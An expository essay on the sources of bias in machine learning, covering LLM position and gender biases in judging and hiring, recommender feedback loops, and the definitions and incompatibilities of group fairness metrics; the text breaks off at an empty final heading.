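A well-known argument about whether data alone explain bias in machine learning took place on Twitter in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry photograph into a sharp face, and users noticed that it turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. PULSE relied on a network trained mostly on pictures of white people, and he said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets and that researchers had explained this many times. LeCun answered that he had been talking only about PULSE and had not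 claimed that data were the only cause.

There is a good case for putting data first. After researchers showed that commercial face recognition worked badly on darker faces, companies collected more varied pictures and the results improved, according to Prospect's *how to make better algorithms*. The data can also contribute much more bias than the algorithm does. In the photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, the activities that leaned towards men had men in 71% of cases on average, 21 points above an even split. Training added an average of 5 points across all activities. Larger datasets can even reduce some of the algorithm's bias, as Leino and colleagues found with weak clues.

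In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) accepts that data cause bias but argues that fixing them is not enough, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that will cause trouble. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she says that such a fix requires engineers to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them. Engineers rarely have either, and a model may still find proxies for those attributes. Hooker therefore wants designers to examine their own choices as well, such as how long they train a model and whether they use differential privacy. Differential privacy protects people's records by limiting how much any one record can affect the model, which also makes it harder for the model to learn patterns that appear in only a few records.

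The experiments support Hooker's general claim that data is not the only cause of bias, since Hall and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky, and Roos and colleagues all changed the amount of bias while using the same data. LeCun may still have been right that training on different pictures would have changed PULSE's output. But a dataset of mostly white faces does not by itself explain why a program would make *everyone* look white. If PULSE favoured the most common kind of face when a blurry picture could match several kinds, nearly all its output faces would be white even though the dataset was only mostly white, just as the lender approves all 100 applicants because 60 will repay.

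Researchers have since extended the argument to language models. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that these models do more than mirror their training data. Their best evidence is a 2025 study in which models selecting candidates developed preferences between social groups invented for the experiment. The training data could not have contained prejudices about these groups, and the researchers had controlled the candidates' real quality. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) describe one way accurate data can produce bias. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen reports of what other people had done, in cases where this clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models still followed the crowd. Yechiam and Tarabeih suspect that models copy such behaviour from scientific papers that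 describe it as a bias.

The claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that models exaggerate the biases in their data is harder to establish. One of the studies they cite for it compared generated images with real-world statistics. Roos and colleagues point out that this study's comparison can't show whether the model amplified the biases in its training data or merely reproduced them. Outside researchers rarely have access to the training data of commercial models, so real-world statistics are often the best comparison they have. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to disclose their data sources and share copies of each model from successive stages of training, which would let researchers measure how much bias each stage adds.

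## Where the line between the two falls

An employer who buys a finished language model can't inspect its training data, but she can test where a distortion comes from. She first changes only the presentation, for instance by listing the same two résumés in the opposite order. Then she gives the same presentation to a different model.

### The two-way test

Suppose résumé X competes with résumé Y, and the employer records how often each of two models picks X.

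| | X listed first | X listed second | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

In this invented example, order affects only model 1. If the employer had tested model 1 alone, she might have concluded that order distorts hiring decisions in general. If she had compared only the averages, she would have found no difference between the models, because each picks X 60% of the time overall. She also needs to run every combination several times, since a model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

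Researchers have often run this test on language models that act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times, and so changed its verdict, in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

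*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss order effects that cancel out. A judge that picks the first slot in a quarter of pairs, whichever answer is there, and the second slot in another quarter scores zero even though half its verdicts depend on order.

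Judges that score one text at a time can have a position bias too, because they choose from a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some models favour the first score on the list and others the last. When a model rates several qualities at once, the order of those qualities also changes the ratings.

### Effects that appear only in some combinations

Order effects have many interactions, meaning that they depend on other factors. GPT-4o-mini, for example, can favour either slot, depending on the task or the wording of the request. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its choice depended on order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it picked whichever summary came second.

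The candidates matter as well. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), when candidates for a nursing job were presented in one particular order, GPT-4 almost never picked a certain candidate in the control condition but almost always did in the treatment condition.

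An interaction makes it misleading to divide an effect between its causes. Suppose a model estimates a salary of $82,000 for a man whose résumé calls him "decisive". It estimates $80,000 if the name is a woman's, if the word is "empathetic", or if both are true. The usual method averages the effect of the name over the two descriptions and the effect of the description over the two names:

name: ½ × [(82,000 − 80,000) + (80,000 − 80,000)] = 1,000

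description: ½ × [(82,000 − 80,000) + (80,000 − 80,000)] = 1,000

Changing either cause alone would remove the whole $2,000 gap, even though the two average effects add up to $2,000 and each seems to be responsible for half. In this design, the average effects always add up to the gap, with or without an interaction, so the sum is no evidence that the causes work separately.

### When a recommender's output becomes the display

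A recommender is a hard case for the test because its algorithm decides what users see. Each of the two equally relevant items from the section on presentation bias gets 400 clicks per 1,000 displays in the first slot and 200 in the second. In the first round, the site shows each item 500 times in each slot, so each should get about 300 clicks. By chance, one gets 310 and the other 290.

The site then puts the item with more clicks first. In every later round, that item gets 400 clicks and the other gets 200. After ten rounds the totals are 3,910 and 2,090, so a chance difference of 20 clicks has grown to 1,820.

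The cause that the test identifies depends on how many rounds the auditor considers. Within a single round, it is presentation. If the site keeps its model but shuffles the slots, both items get about 300 clicks. Replacing the model while keeping the slots changes nothing, because the model no longer affects where the items appear. Over ten rounds, however, a different algorithm would also remove the gap. If it divided clicks by the chance of being noticed and alternated items with similar scores, each item would get about 300 clicks a round.

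This is why Mehrabi and colleagues call their definitions of bias "intertwined" and warn readers to consider how the biases affect one another.

Loops like this also occur without a screen. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes managers who watch one factory more closely than the others. They find more mistakes there, which seems to justify watching it even more closely. But a loop can also reduce a bias. If a lender approves a few people from a neighbourhood it had wrongly considered risky, their repayments will raise the scores of later applicants from there.

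### When a model favours the first option

On a recommender site, it is the users who favour the first slot. When a language model compares two résumés, the model itself may do so. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, an old formula for paired comparisons that can include the effect of order. In a simple version, the odds that the model picks X are

q × b when X comes first, and q / b when X comes second

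Here q is the odds that the model would pick X over Y based only on the content of the résumés, and b is the factor by which coming first multiplies a résumé's odds. If b is 1, order has no effect. Suppose the model picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 50% when it comes second. Then q × b = 4 and q / b = 1, so both q and b are 2. Without the order effect, the model would pick X with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. An employer who had tried only the first order would know that q × b is 4, but not how much of that came from the content of the résumés.

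b depends on the model, but it affects nobody until someone puts one résumé first. The employer can remove the effect by finding a model with b = 1, or cancel most of it by giving each résumé the first slot half the time. The effect is presentation bias in the wide sense because it depends on order, and also algorithmic bias in the narrow sense because neither résumé contains a reason to favour the first slot.

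### Twelve versions of the same résumé

Order is easy to vary because reversing it leaves the information unchanged. Names and descriptions are harder to vary. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 public résumés without names, from 24 occupational categories, and wrote twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions listed the same jobs, education and skills but differed in the name, title and pronouns, in a clause about affiliations and languages, and in a few descriptive words. For example, one woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while her male counterpart was "technical" and a "technical lead".

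Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) processed all 29,808 versions in two roles, as a recruiter working under time pressure with no training in avoiding bias and as a senior HR expert with fairness training. For each version, the models estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

When the models considered the entire profile, every model gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles. The gap was between 0.98% and 2.82% of the female average, or $756 to $2,715. It stayed positive in all 48 ways Keita and colleagues analysed the data. But it was small compared with the variation between résumés, and for a single résumé either version could get the higher estimate.

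Differences between racial groups were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons were statistically significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama. In a separate check, models identified the White versions as White in only 8% of answers, mostly because they replied that they couldn't tell.

GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs often differed between the male and female versions of a résumé. In a small check with eight résumés, the lists differed about as much between two identical requests. Repeated runs are therefore necessary, because without them this variation could look like discrimination.

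The main experiment changed the name and the descriptive words together, so it couldn't show which one the models reacted to. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions, and also paired the male names with the female descriptions and the female names with the male descriptions. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then, so they tested four models. The table gives the increase in salary as a percentage of the average for the original female versions.

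| Role | Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Recruiter | DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Recruiter | Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Recruiter | Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| Senior expert | GPT-4o-mini | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Senior expert | DeepSeek | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Senior expert | Llama | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
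| Senior expert | Mistral | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The male-coded description raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. The two interacted significantly only for Mistral as the ordinary recruiter. The shares are rough because they come from only 300 résumés, but neither cause explains the whole gap in every model.

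The description is less clearly a case of presentation bias than the name is. A recruiter could reasonably think that "technical lead" and "people manager" describe different experience, and Keita and colleagues accept that some of the wording may be professionally relevant. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to content.

The comparison between models has weaknesses too. Mistral ran with different settings from the others, so differences in the table may come partly from the settings. Mistral 7B also dates from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

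Other studies have found the opposite preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites David Rozado's evaluation, in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. The paper suggests that the direction of the preference may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions. Keita and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the type of output matters, since a model might prefer to interview a woman and still estimate a lower salary for her.

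### Which input data?

Whether the salary gap is algorithmic bias in the narrow sense depends on what counts as "input data". A language model has two kinds of input: the text it was trained on and the prompt it receives.

If the prompt counts as the input data, the part of the gap that comes from the name is algorithmic bias. The two versions describe the same work, and nothing in them justifies paying a man more. The part that comes from the description is harder to classify, because the researchers wrote a difference between men and women into the prompt to reflect how letters of recommendation often describe women as warm and men as assertive. In that part, the bias is already in the prompt, and the model turns it into a difference in pay.

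If the input data is the training set, the model may have inherited the whole gap. Women still earn less than comparable men, and a model trained on text about jobs and pay could learn this. If the training text implied a 5% gap and the model's estimates differed by 2%, the model would have reduced the bias in its data. The same 2% counts as bias added by the model if the input data is the prompt.

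The narrow definition fits older systems better, because a bank's past loans are the obvious input to its software. For a language model, anyone who uses the term should specify which input they mean. An employer can test only for bias the model adds to what is in the prompt, while a developer also needs to know whether the bias comes from the training data, to judge whether changing that data would help.

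### Two other classifications

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems by when it arises. Pre-existing bias comes from society and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the design, including the limits of the hardware. One of their examples is a database for matching organ donors with patients, where people on the first screen have an advantage over those on later screens. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because the users or their values have changed since it was designed.

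Suresh and Guttag instead follow the steps of building a system and list seven sources of harm:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate but reflect a world that leads to harmful results.
- Representation bias: the data include too few people of some kind.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor substitute for what it should measure, such as arrests for crime.
- Aggregation bias: one model covers groups that need different treatment.
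- Learning bias: choices made in training widen differences in performance.
- Evaluation bias: the test data don't resemble the people who will use the system.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than its intended purpose.

Neither classification has a separate category for presentation bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum's donor database example places it under technical bias, but a recommender that keeps learning from how users respond to what it displays also has emergent bias. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, a click that depends on an item's position is a measurement problem, and an item that nobody sees is a representation problem. A language model that favours the first option fits their list of biases poorly. Learning bias is the closest category, although nobody may know which training choice caused the model to favour that option.

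Suresh and Guttag's list is more useful to an engineer because each source of bias corresponds to a step she can change. Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories are broader, but they highlight problems that develop after a system is in use. Suresh and Guttag say their categories can overlap, and they deliberately provide no checklist of repairs.

### Choosing a repair

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why the source of bias matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable, so he adds more women to his data, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings by people who underrated women, and the new records have the same fault, so he needs better labels.

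*DIAL* describes repairing order effects either by correcting verdicts when the model is used or by retraining the model. An employer can correct verdicts without the developer's help by running comparisons in different orders. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a few random orders are enough to reduce the error for most models, but agreement with human ratings improves mainly in models with a strong bias. Retraining can reward a model for giving the same verdict in both orders, but a consistent model may still prefer the wrong candidate, so *DIAL* treats matching human preferences as a separate step.

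Changing the order does not affect a salary gap that comes from names, and instructions do not reliably reduce it. Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary only on the name, while still giving them the full profile, and this widened the gap in eight of ten cases. Giving the model the persona of a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the gap in seven of fifteen comparisons and widened it in two.

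An employer could instead hide the name, title and pronouns. For the ordinary recruiter, the results of the 300-résumé experiment suggest this might remove more than half of DeepSeek's gap and about a third of Mistral's, but none of GPT-4o-mini's. Keita and colleagues did not test this, and a model may treat a missing name differently from a man's or a woman's. The rest of the gap comes from the description, so the employer would also have to standardise that, which might remove information about the candidate's experience.

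## Group fairness metrics and what they measure

Fairness researchers usually rely on group fairness metrics to tell whether a repair to a biased system worked. These metrics compare rates of decisions or errors between groups. According to Barocas and colleagues, researchers have proposed dozens of them. Five come up often: statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration.

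### The five definitions

Let D = 1 mean that a lender approves an application, Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and G be the applicant's group. A vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the approval rate among applicants in group A.

Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity considers only the applicants who would repay and requires the lender to approve the same share of them in each group. This share is the true positive rate (TPR):

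P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds a condition about the applicants who would default. The lender must also approve the same share of them in each group, which is the false positive rate (FPR):

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Predictive parity starts from the people the lender approved and requires the same share of them to repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

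The opening section's example of 200 loan applicants gives these results:

| Metric | Rate it compares | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approvals among all applicants | 62/100 = 62% | 48/100 = 48% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approvals among those who would repay | 54/60 = 90% | 36/40 = 90% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The same, and approvals among those who would default | 90% and 8/40 = 20% | 90% and 12/60 = 20% | Yes |
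| Predictive parity | Repayment among the approved | 54/62 = 87% | 36/48 = 75% | No |

Calibration concerns the score S that the lender computes before it applies a threshold. Scores are calibrated if 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, 40% of those who score 0.4 repay, and so on. As a fairness metric, calibration must hold within each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

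The 200-applicant example doesn't list everyone's score, so readers can't check calibration from it. The earlier example of applicants with short credit histories fails the calibration test, because they all scored 0.65 but 50% of those in group A and 80% of those in group B repaid.

The lender applies the same threshold of 0.7 to everybody, but it fails two of the four metrics in the table. Applicants in B can object that it approves fewer of them, while applicants in A can object that it seems more lenient with B, because 25% of the borrowers it approves from B default, compared with 13% from A. The default rates can differ under a single threshold if more of the approved applicants in A score far above it.

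A real lender could check statistical parity and predictive parity from its own records, but it would have to estimate the true and false positive rates because of the selective labels problem.

The word "positive" can also cause confusion. Here it means approval, so a false negative is a good applicant whom the lender turns away. As Barocas and colleagues point out, in systems used to find high-risk people, "positive" often means the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone wrongly treated as a risk.

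### How large a gap is too large?

Exact equality is rare, so auditors allow some difference. The commonly used four-fifths rule requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The lender's ratio is 48/62 = 0.77, which fails. Two more approvals in group B would have made it 50/62 = 0.81, which passes.

Ferrara objects to this comparison of a single number with a fixed threshold because it leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. If the 200 applicants are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap in approvals runs from about 0 to 28 points. The lender's pass on equal opportunity is also uncertain. Both groups have a true positive rate of 90%, but those figures come from only 60 and 40 people, so the real rates could differ by up to about 12 points in either direction.

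The problem gets worse when auditors look at combinations of attributes, such as older Black women, because these groups are smaller. Ferrara's thesis proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to group size. The test also identifies the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size, so an auditor can tell "no disparity" from "not enough data".

### Why equal error rates give unequal approval rates

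The people a lender approves in a group include some who would repay and some who would default. If p is the group's base rate of repayment, then

approval rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

For group A this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62, and for group B it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. Both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B) = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

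The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay, so its decisions predict repayment no better than chance. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its gap would equal the 20-point difference in base rates.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)Compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse this conflict in detail. They credit an earlier paper, *Fairness Metrics* by Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), with a similar result. Their own contribution is partly a way of drawing the trade-off. If a lender fixes the approval rate at q, the formula above becomes a straight line:

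TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q/p

The slope depends on the base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different lines. The lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, which is the lottery. At any other point, equal approval rates require unequal error rates.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. It has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, 10% of whom do. The table shows four ways of selecting applications, with the figure for experienced workers first.

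| Selection | TPR | FPR | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Equal selection and equal TPR | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection and equal FPR | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |

In the last row, the bank selects the same share of each group but misses 55% of the experienced workers who would repay, compared with 20% of the young workers who would repay.

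The paper also examines a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for organisations that use profiling to pick people for investigation. The framework compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is statistical parity in another form. In the lending example, group A makes up 50% of applicants and 56% of approvals. Investigators like such checks because they can run them without knowing anyone's true outcome. But groups can have equal selection rates and unequal error rates, or the reverse. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at base rates before they interpret the result. This is sensible but often difficult, since estimating base rates requires outcome data, and the auditors chose statistical parity because they didn't have it.

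### The results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues

Two better-known results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Its developer, Northpointe, defended it by arguing that it satisfied predictive parity.

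Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the two findings are compatible. If base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, a system that satisfies predictive parity can't also have equal error rates. The reason is visible in a formula that Barocas and colleagues use for their own proof, in which PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay:

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

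With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the PPV is 0.54/0.62 = 87% for group A and 0.36/0.48 = 75% for group B. When two groups have the same error rates, the group with the higher base rate has the higher PPV, unless the lender approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. As Mehrabi and colleagues summarise it, calibration conflicts with "balancing" the positive and negative classes except in highly constrained special cases. Balance means that the average score of people who would repay is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who would default.

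A short calculation shows why. Call the average score m₁ among people who would repay and m₀ among people who would default. If scores are calibrated within a group, their overall average equals the group's base rate, so

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀

If both groups have the same m₁ and m₀, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. The special cases are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

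Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in each group. Group A has 100 applicants at 0.8 and 50 at 0.2, and group B has 50 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.2. The base rates of repayment are 60% in A and 40% in B. People who would repay have an average score of 0.73 in A but 0.60 in B, even though each score is equally accurate in both groups.

These conflicts arise when both conditions apply to the same quantity. Barocas and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system whose scores are calibrated by group and whose yes-or-no decisions satisfy equalized odds. The lender with 200 applicants could have such a system, since its decisions satisfy equalized odds and the table doesn't rule out calibrated scores. Predictive parity still fails because that metric applies to the decisions.

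### Reasons for choosing one metric over another

When base rates differ, a lender has to choose which metric matters most. The case for statistical parity is that every group has an equal claim to loans or jobs, or that the recorded outcomes are too unreliable to use. Its main weakness is that it ignores whom the lender or employer selects within each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies statistical parity, but the carelessly chosen employees perform worse and give their group a bad record.

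A variant called conditional statistical parity compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Mehrabi and colleagues describe a well-known case where this makes a difference. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men to its graduate programmes, but within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. But the result depends on which factors the auditor accepts as legitimate. An employer who wanted to exclude a group could demand a degree that few of its members have, and an auditor who compared only people with the same education would find nothing wrong.

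Equalized odds takes account of merit, as far as the outcome data measure it. Critics object that the most accurate predictor usually has different error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing them makes predictions worse than necessary for some people. Barocas and colleagues reply that the metric draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. A lender that must report its error rates by group also has a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. Neither argument helps if the label itself is unfair, for instance if a "good employee" is one whom a prejudiced manager rated highly.

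Calibration is the easiest of these metrics to satisfy because ordinary training often produces it, and in those cases requiring it changes little. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. They imposed no fairness requirement, yet the scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Ordinary training generally produces calibration for each group only if the model can detect group membership from the data, which was impossible in the example of short credit histories.

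### How surveys sort the definitions

Barocas and colleagues reduce the dozens of fairness definitions to three conditions. Independence, or statistical parity, means that decisions are unrelated to group membership. Separation, or equalized odds, means that decisions are unrelated to group membership among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency, which is essentially calibration by group, means that the true outcome is unrelated to group membership among people with the same score.

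*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same scheme and treats predictive parity as a weaker form of sufficiency. For yes-or-no decisions, full sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among the people the lender declined. In the lending example, those rates are 16% in group A (6 of 38) and 8% in group B (4 of 52).

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) sorts statistical definitions of fairness by the information they require. Statistical parity needs only the predictions, while predictive parity also needs the actual outcomes. Verma and Rubin collected twenty definitions and applied them to one model they trained on German credit records from 1994, to test whether the model discriminated by gender. It failed statistical parity but satisfied conditional statistical parity and predictive parity.

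Mehrabi and colleagues list ten definitions of fairness and classify them by whom each one protects. Some compare groups, while others compare individuals, for instance by requiring similar predictions for similar people. A third type checks a group metric across many subgroups. Their list omits predictive parity but includes treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. The lender has identical error rates in both groups but fails this test, because the ratio uses numbers of people, which depend on the base rates. The ratio is 6/8 = 0.75 in group A and 4/12 = 0.33 in group B.

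The surveys disagree about names as well as categories:

- "Group fairness" usually means the whole family of metrics, but Carey and Wu, in *The Fairness Field Guide*, use it for statistical parity alone.
- "Predictive equality" means equal false positive rates, "predictive parity" means equal repayment among the approved, and some authors call full sufficiency "overall predictive parity".
- "Disparate treatment" is a legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Bargh and colleagues connect it with equalized odds, while *Algorithmic Fairness: Not a Purely Technical but Socio-Technical Property* (2025) uses it for a formula about approval rates.

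Even "statistical parity" has more than one formula. The 2025 paper defines it as the difference between two groups' approval rates, but notes that other researchers compare each group's rate with the overall rate. The lender approves 55% of all applicants, so the first formula gives a gap of 14 points and the second a gap of 7. Garg and colleagues complain that such differences make fairness measures hard to compare. An audit should therefore state its formula as well as the name of its metric.

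### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, has become sceptical of judging fairness by an algorithm's statistical properties. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to the institution that makes decisions and not to its algorithm. In his view, the algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

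One of his examples is Kentucky, which introduced risk scores to help judges set bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed the difference between counties.

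Narayanan also criticises the bias audits that companies use to promote hiring software. He knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product can predict job performance. When German journalists tested one program that rates video interviews, it gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A program that chose applicants at random would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, as the lottery does, so a company could pass an audit on those metrics with a product that doesn't work. Employers also use these programs mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call centre work, so poorer applicants face them more often. Metrics for a single system don't measure this difference.

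Finally, Narayanan argues that some disputes are political. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks researchers could find a fairness definition to support almost any view of how much Amazon should do about the disparity, and that the public should decide.

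He would still keep the metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the wider system. He also credits public pressure over discrimination with some real changes, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé screener that was biased against women.

Narayanan's earlier book with Barocas and Hardt contains a good reply to his objection. The three accept that discrimination is only part of a larger injustice, but argue that studying it lets people put pressure on a particular company or agency. A bank, for example, can change its own lending even though it can't end wealth inequality. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also defends fairness as a goal. According to Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, she holds that making algorithms fair is morally important, even though no system can be completely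 fair.

The Kentucky example also supports a narrower conclusion than Narayanan's. The evidence of unequal benefit comes from comparing judges' decisions, rather than scores, across groups. A lender can do the same by computing each group's approval rate after loan officers have overruled the model. Comparing final decisions answers the complaint that auditors measure the wrong stage of the process, but not the complaints about useless hiring software or about who is subjected to it.

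Satisfying a group fairness metric also does little for people who need to challenge a decision. Narayanan says many harms come from a lack of explanations and appeals in individual cases, especially when governments use automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the entire cabinet to resign in 2021. Equalizing the rates of false accusation across groups would not have helped any of the accused learn what evidence the government had against them or how to contest it.

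## Why a group metric cannot judge one case

The declined loan applicant has the same problem as the people accused in the Dutch scandal. The lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in each group, and she is one of those it missed. If she complains, the lender can point to its equal rates, but there are good reasons to think that they don't answer her. The argument has three premises:

1. A group metric compares a rate in one group with the same rate in another.
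2. A single case belongs to one group, so there is nobody from whom to calculate the other group's rate.
3. The metric depends on how many people have each combination of group, outcome and decision, and not on who those people are.

The first two premises imply that the metric is undefined for a single case. The third implies that its value for the whole dataset doesn't settle whether the lender treated any particular person fairly. The second conclusion matters more in practice. Nobody tries to calculate equalized odds from one letter, but an institution may well answer a complaint by citing its overall results, as Connecticut did in a case that reached the US Supreme Court.

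### A table with one person in it

Suppose an auditor has only the declined applicant's case. She belongs to group B, she would have repaid and the lender refused her.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all applicants (statistical parity) | 0/0 | 0/1 |
| Approvals among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 0/0 | 0/1 |
| Approvals among those who would default (the rest of equalized odds) | 0/0 | 0/0 |
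| Repayment among the approved (predictive parity) | 0/0 | 0/0 |

A rate of 0/1 is zero because the lender had one applicant and did not approve them, while a rate of 0/0 is undefined because there was no applicant. Every comparison in the table includes at least one undefined rate.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven criteria and counts two of them as satisfied when a ratio is undefined in both groups. If an auditor did the same for predictive parity, the lender would satisfy it in this applicant's case. But the lender would also satisfy it for any single refusal, including one based openly on the applicant's race.

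Hedden also states his criteria in terms of expected rates, because chance alone can make the observed rates differ. Expected rates still cannot be used to judge one case, even though a probability can apply to one person. The expected approval rate in group A depends on how the lender treats people in group A, and the declined applicant's case contains no information about that. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends group criteria but accepts that individuals have no meaningful base rates or error rates of their own.

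### The same counts with different people

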